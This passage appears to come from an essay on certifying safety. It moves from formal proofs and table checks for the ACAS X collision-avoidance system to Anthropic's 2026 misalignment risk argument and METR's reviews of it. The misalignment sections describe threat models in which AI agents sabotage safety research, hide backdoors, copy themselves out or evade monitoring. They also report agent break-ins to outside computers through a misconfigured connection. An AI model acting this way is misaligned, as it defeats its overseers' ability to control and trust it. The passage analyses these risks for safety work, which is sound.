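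**The proof.** Suppose the advice is to climb at a rate of at least $v_{lo}$, and the aircraft's current rate of climb is $v$. The slowest response that follows the advice is to accelerate upwards at a set minimum $a$ until the aircraft reaches $v_{lo}$, and then to hold that rate. After $t$ seconds the aircraft has gained a height of

$$h(t)=\begin{cases} vt+\tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{if } t<\dfrac{v_{lo}-v}{a},\\[2mm] v_{lo}\,t-\dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

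Any other response that follows the advice keeps the aircraft at least this high. So if the other aircraft, called the intruder, is more than 100 feet below this path whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally, the advice is safe however the pilot carries it out. Jeannin and colleagues proved this in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. They also proved similar conditions for the other kinds of advice, slow pilots, and advice that changes during the encounter.

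Two aircraft are in level flight, 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 200 feet per second. The advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. The aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after 17.5 seconds. By then even the slowest permitted climb has gained 399 feet, so the advice is safe if the intruder is less than 299 feet higher at the start. If the pilot stays level for five seconds before reacting, that figure drops to 174 feet. With an intruder 200 feet higher, the advice is therefore provably safe if the pilot reacts promptly, but a five-second delay can lead to a near collision.

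The table has about 648 billion grid points, covering seven variables with between 25 and 187 values each. Jeannin and colleagues compared the table with their conditions in about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the condition and some other advice would have met it.

Jeannin and colleagues first required all advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. Out of about 196 billion situations in which ACAS X had not yet given any advice, about 15 billion, or 8%, were counterexamples. Many of them were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. They then proved a looser condition, which accepts advice that a later correction can still make safe. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. In another 11 to 14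 billion situations, no available advice met the looser condition, so changing the ACAS X table alone could not have made the system pass there.

In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, closing at 200 feet per second and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both carry on, they pass each other 20 seconds later, about 560 feet apart in height. But the table's advice was to avoid climbing. A pilot who levelled off at once would pass within about 30 feet of the intruder's height, unless ACAS X changed its advice in time. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

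Changing only the model's assumptions about the pilot greatly changes the number of counterexamples. For a pilot who takes five seconds to react, there are 32 million counterexamples to the looser condition if the model keeps the vertical speed almost constant during the delay and fixes the acceleration afterwards. For the same table, there are 899 million if the model allows acceleration of up to half of gravity during the delay and some extra acceleration afterwards.

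The proof also assumes that both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course, that the intruder never changes its vertical speed, and that the pilot follows the advice. The last assumption excludes situations like the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which two aircraft collided after air traffic control and the older warning system gave conflicting advice. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games* (2021) drops some of these assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre too.

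The comparison with the table assumes perfect knowledge of where both aircraft are, and it covers only the grid points. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, because it guarantees nothing about situations between the points.

Counting grid points doesn't give the risk to passengers either. Even 899 million counterexamples are only 0.14% of the grid, but aircraft don't meet at random grid points. If one real encounter in 1,000 falls among these situations, the danger is a thousand times greater than if one in a million does. Estimating that share requires a model of how aircraft encounter one another, and Kochenderfer and three colleagues published one in 2008. Other researchers have estimated the risk by simulating large numbers of encounters, some based on recorded flights, but the accuracy of their estimates depends on how well they chose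 the encounters.

Researchers have also run a probabilistic model checker on an MDP based on the one behind the table. This check can show that the table does badly by the designers' own standards, but not that the designers were wrong about pilots, because both MDPs make the same assumption about them. Jeannin and colleagues deliberately used a different model from the designers'.

The answer to both questions is yes for the claim that the table's advice meets the looser condition at every grid point where some advice would. The check finished in eight days and found the claim false. Complexity was the obstacle to extending a proof to the situations between grid points, at least with the methods of 2016. For the claim that real aircraft will stay apart, the obstacle is mainly the model.

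Making that model more faithful quickly makes complexity an obstacle again. Describing a second intruder in the same detail would multiply the number of grid points by about 786 million, to roughly $5\times10^{20}$. At the same speed, the comparison would take about 17 million years.

Some designs for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, replace the table with neural networks. The verification competition's networks with five inputs and 300 units come from that work. A verifier may not have to examine a network's choice in every situation. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* separates situations in which the aircraft can still avoid the intruder at the next step, whatever it does now, from those in which it must act correctly at once, so the verifier can concentrate on the second group. But this only reduces the computation, and the accuracy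 of the separation depends on the model of how the intruder moves.

### A general-purpose agent on the internet

No comparable model exists for an AI agent that can browse the web, write software and send messages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer argues for the safety of such agents without such a model. It covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

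The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the argument. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code, copying itself to outside computers or undermining decisions in a major government. It then divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects most of what a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, the expected harm is the product of, roughly, how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would lead to, and how likely it is that nobody would stop the harm.

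The factors are mostly given in words, not numbers. Known misalignment certainly exists, but Anthropic rates the harm from it as low. It considers pervasive unknown misalignment very unlikely, but thinks that if it did exist, it would be only "somewhat likely" to be stopped before a catastrophe. These words can't show that a risk is below a numerical limit. If "low" means one in ten, two low factors multiply to one in 100, but if it means one in 100, they multiply to one in 10,000.

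The factors may also fail together. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to evade the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and monitor them. If that claim is wrong, a lack of observed sabotage is much weaker evidence that none occurred, and monitors are less likely to stop it. Suppose two factors are each 0.01 if the claim is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, and there is a 5% chance that it is wrong. Multiplying the average values of the factors gives a risk of about 0.0012, but the actual risk is about 0.0126, about ten times as high.

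METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

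The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR had much more access for a companion review of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

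An argument from limited capability has to be made again for each stronger model. A proof that held for any agent inside a given boundary would avoid this, but neither Anthropic nor METR offers one. Anthropic's argument contains no environment model with states and transition probabilities, and no theorem about what its models will do. Its "risk model" lists things that could go wrong and gives reasons why each is unlikely, which is close to the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends. Similarly, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed test suites, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

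**Would people believe a certificate if computation were free?** Free computation would help with one part of the argument. With the weights and unlimited time, a verifier could run the model on all of the roughly $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible contexts and record its responses. But someone would still have to know which contexts will actually arise and which responses will hurt anyone.

Anthropic's definition of the danger makes the second part especially hard. It includes actions that raise "the risk of future significantly harmful outcomes", for example by altering the results of safety research. To check an agent against this definition, a verifier would have to predict what researchers will do with the altered results and how that will affect later AI systems. These predictions depend on facts about the researchers that more computation can't supply.

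People can be wrong about much simpler parts of an agent's surroundings. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, a configuration error had left an internet connection open. A proof that the agents could not reach an outside computer might have been valid but still assumed that there was no connection. Anthropic also missed some of the affected transcripts in its first search, and found them only while collecting material for METR. Safeguards can also be missing from the real system. According to The Next Web, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for about 11 months, during 133 million conversations with contractors.

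The remedy depends on whether such a failure comes from the environment or the agent. Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this claim, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A certifier has to consider both causes together, because correcting the connection would repair the environment model but would not show what the agent does whenever it wrongly thinks its targets are simulated.

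**Would the check finish if somebody supplied a correct model?** No existing tool could finish it. Verifying an agent with limited context, storage and running time is still PSPACE-complete, and a model of the internet would add an enormous number of states. This answer is less certain than the answer about belief, because a short proof might exist for some agent designed to be verified.

Both obstacles stop a certificate for today's general-purpose agents, but a correct model would help more than unlimited computation, because a developer without a model would have nothing to simulate. If a developer had a correct model of the internet and its users that was fast enough to run as a simulator, they could run the agent in it millions of times and use the ordinary sample bounds, even if a full check remained impossible. A perfect simulation would also give the agent no clue that it was in a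 test. These runs wouldn't cover an attacker who searches for the one input that causes harm, but they would provide much better evidence than the developer has now.

### Different claims about the same agent

Which obstacle applies depends on the claim being certified rather than on the agent, so the last three rows of the table could all describe the same language model.

| Claim | Believed, given free computation? | Finished, given a correct model? | Obstacle |
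|---|---|---|---|
| The ACAS X table meets the looser condition at every grid point where some advice would | Yes, for the assumed motion | Yes, in eight days | Neither; the claim was false |
| A corrected table would also do so between the points | Yes, for the assumed motion | Not with the methods of 2016 | Complexity |
| Real aircraft that use ACAS X stay apart | Only if people trust the model of pilots and encounters | For one intruder, probably; for two, not on the same grid | Mainly the model |
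| A language model never prints a certain string, whatever it reads | Yes | No, in general | Complexity |
| An agent behind a monitor never uploads a file labelled sensitive | Yes, if the descriptions of its tools are right | Yes | Neither |
| An agent on the open internet never contributes to a catastrophe | No | No | Both |

A faster verifier could certify the claim about the string, because that claim needs no model of the world. It would not help certify the claim about catastrophe, because nobody could specify what the verifier should check.
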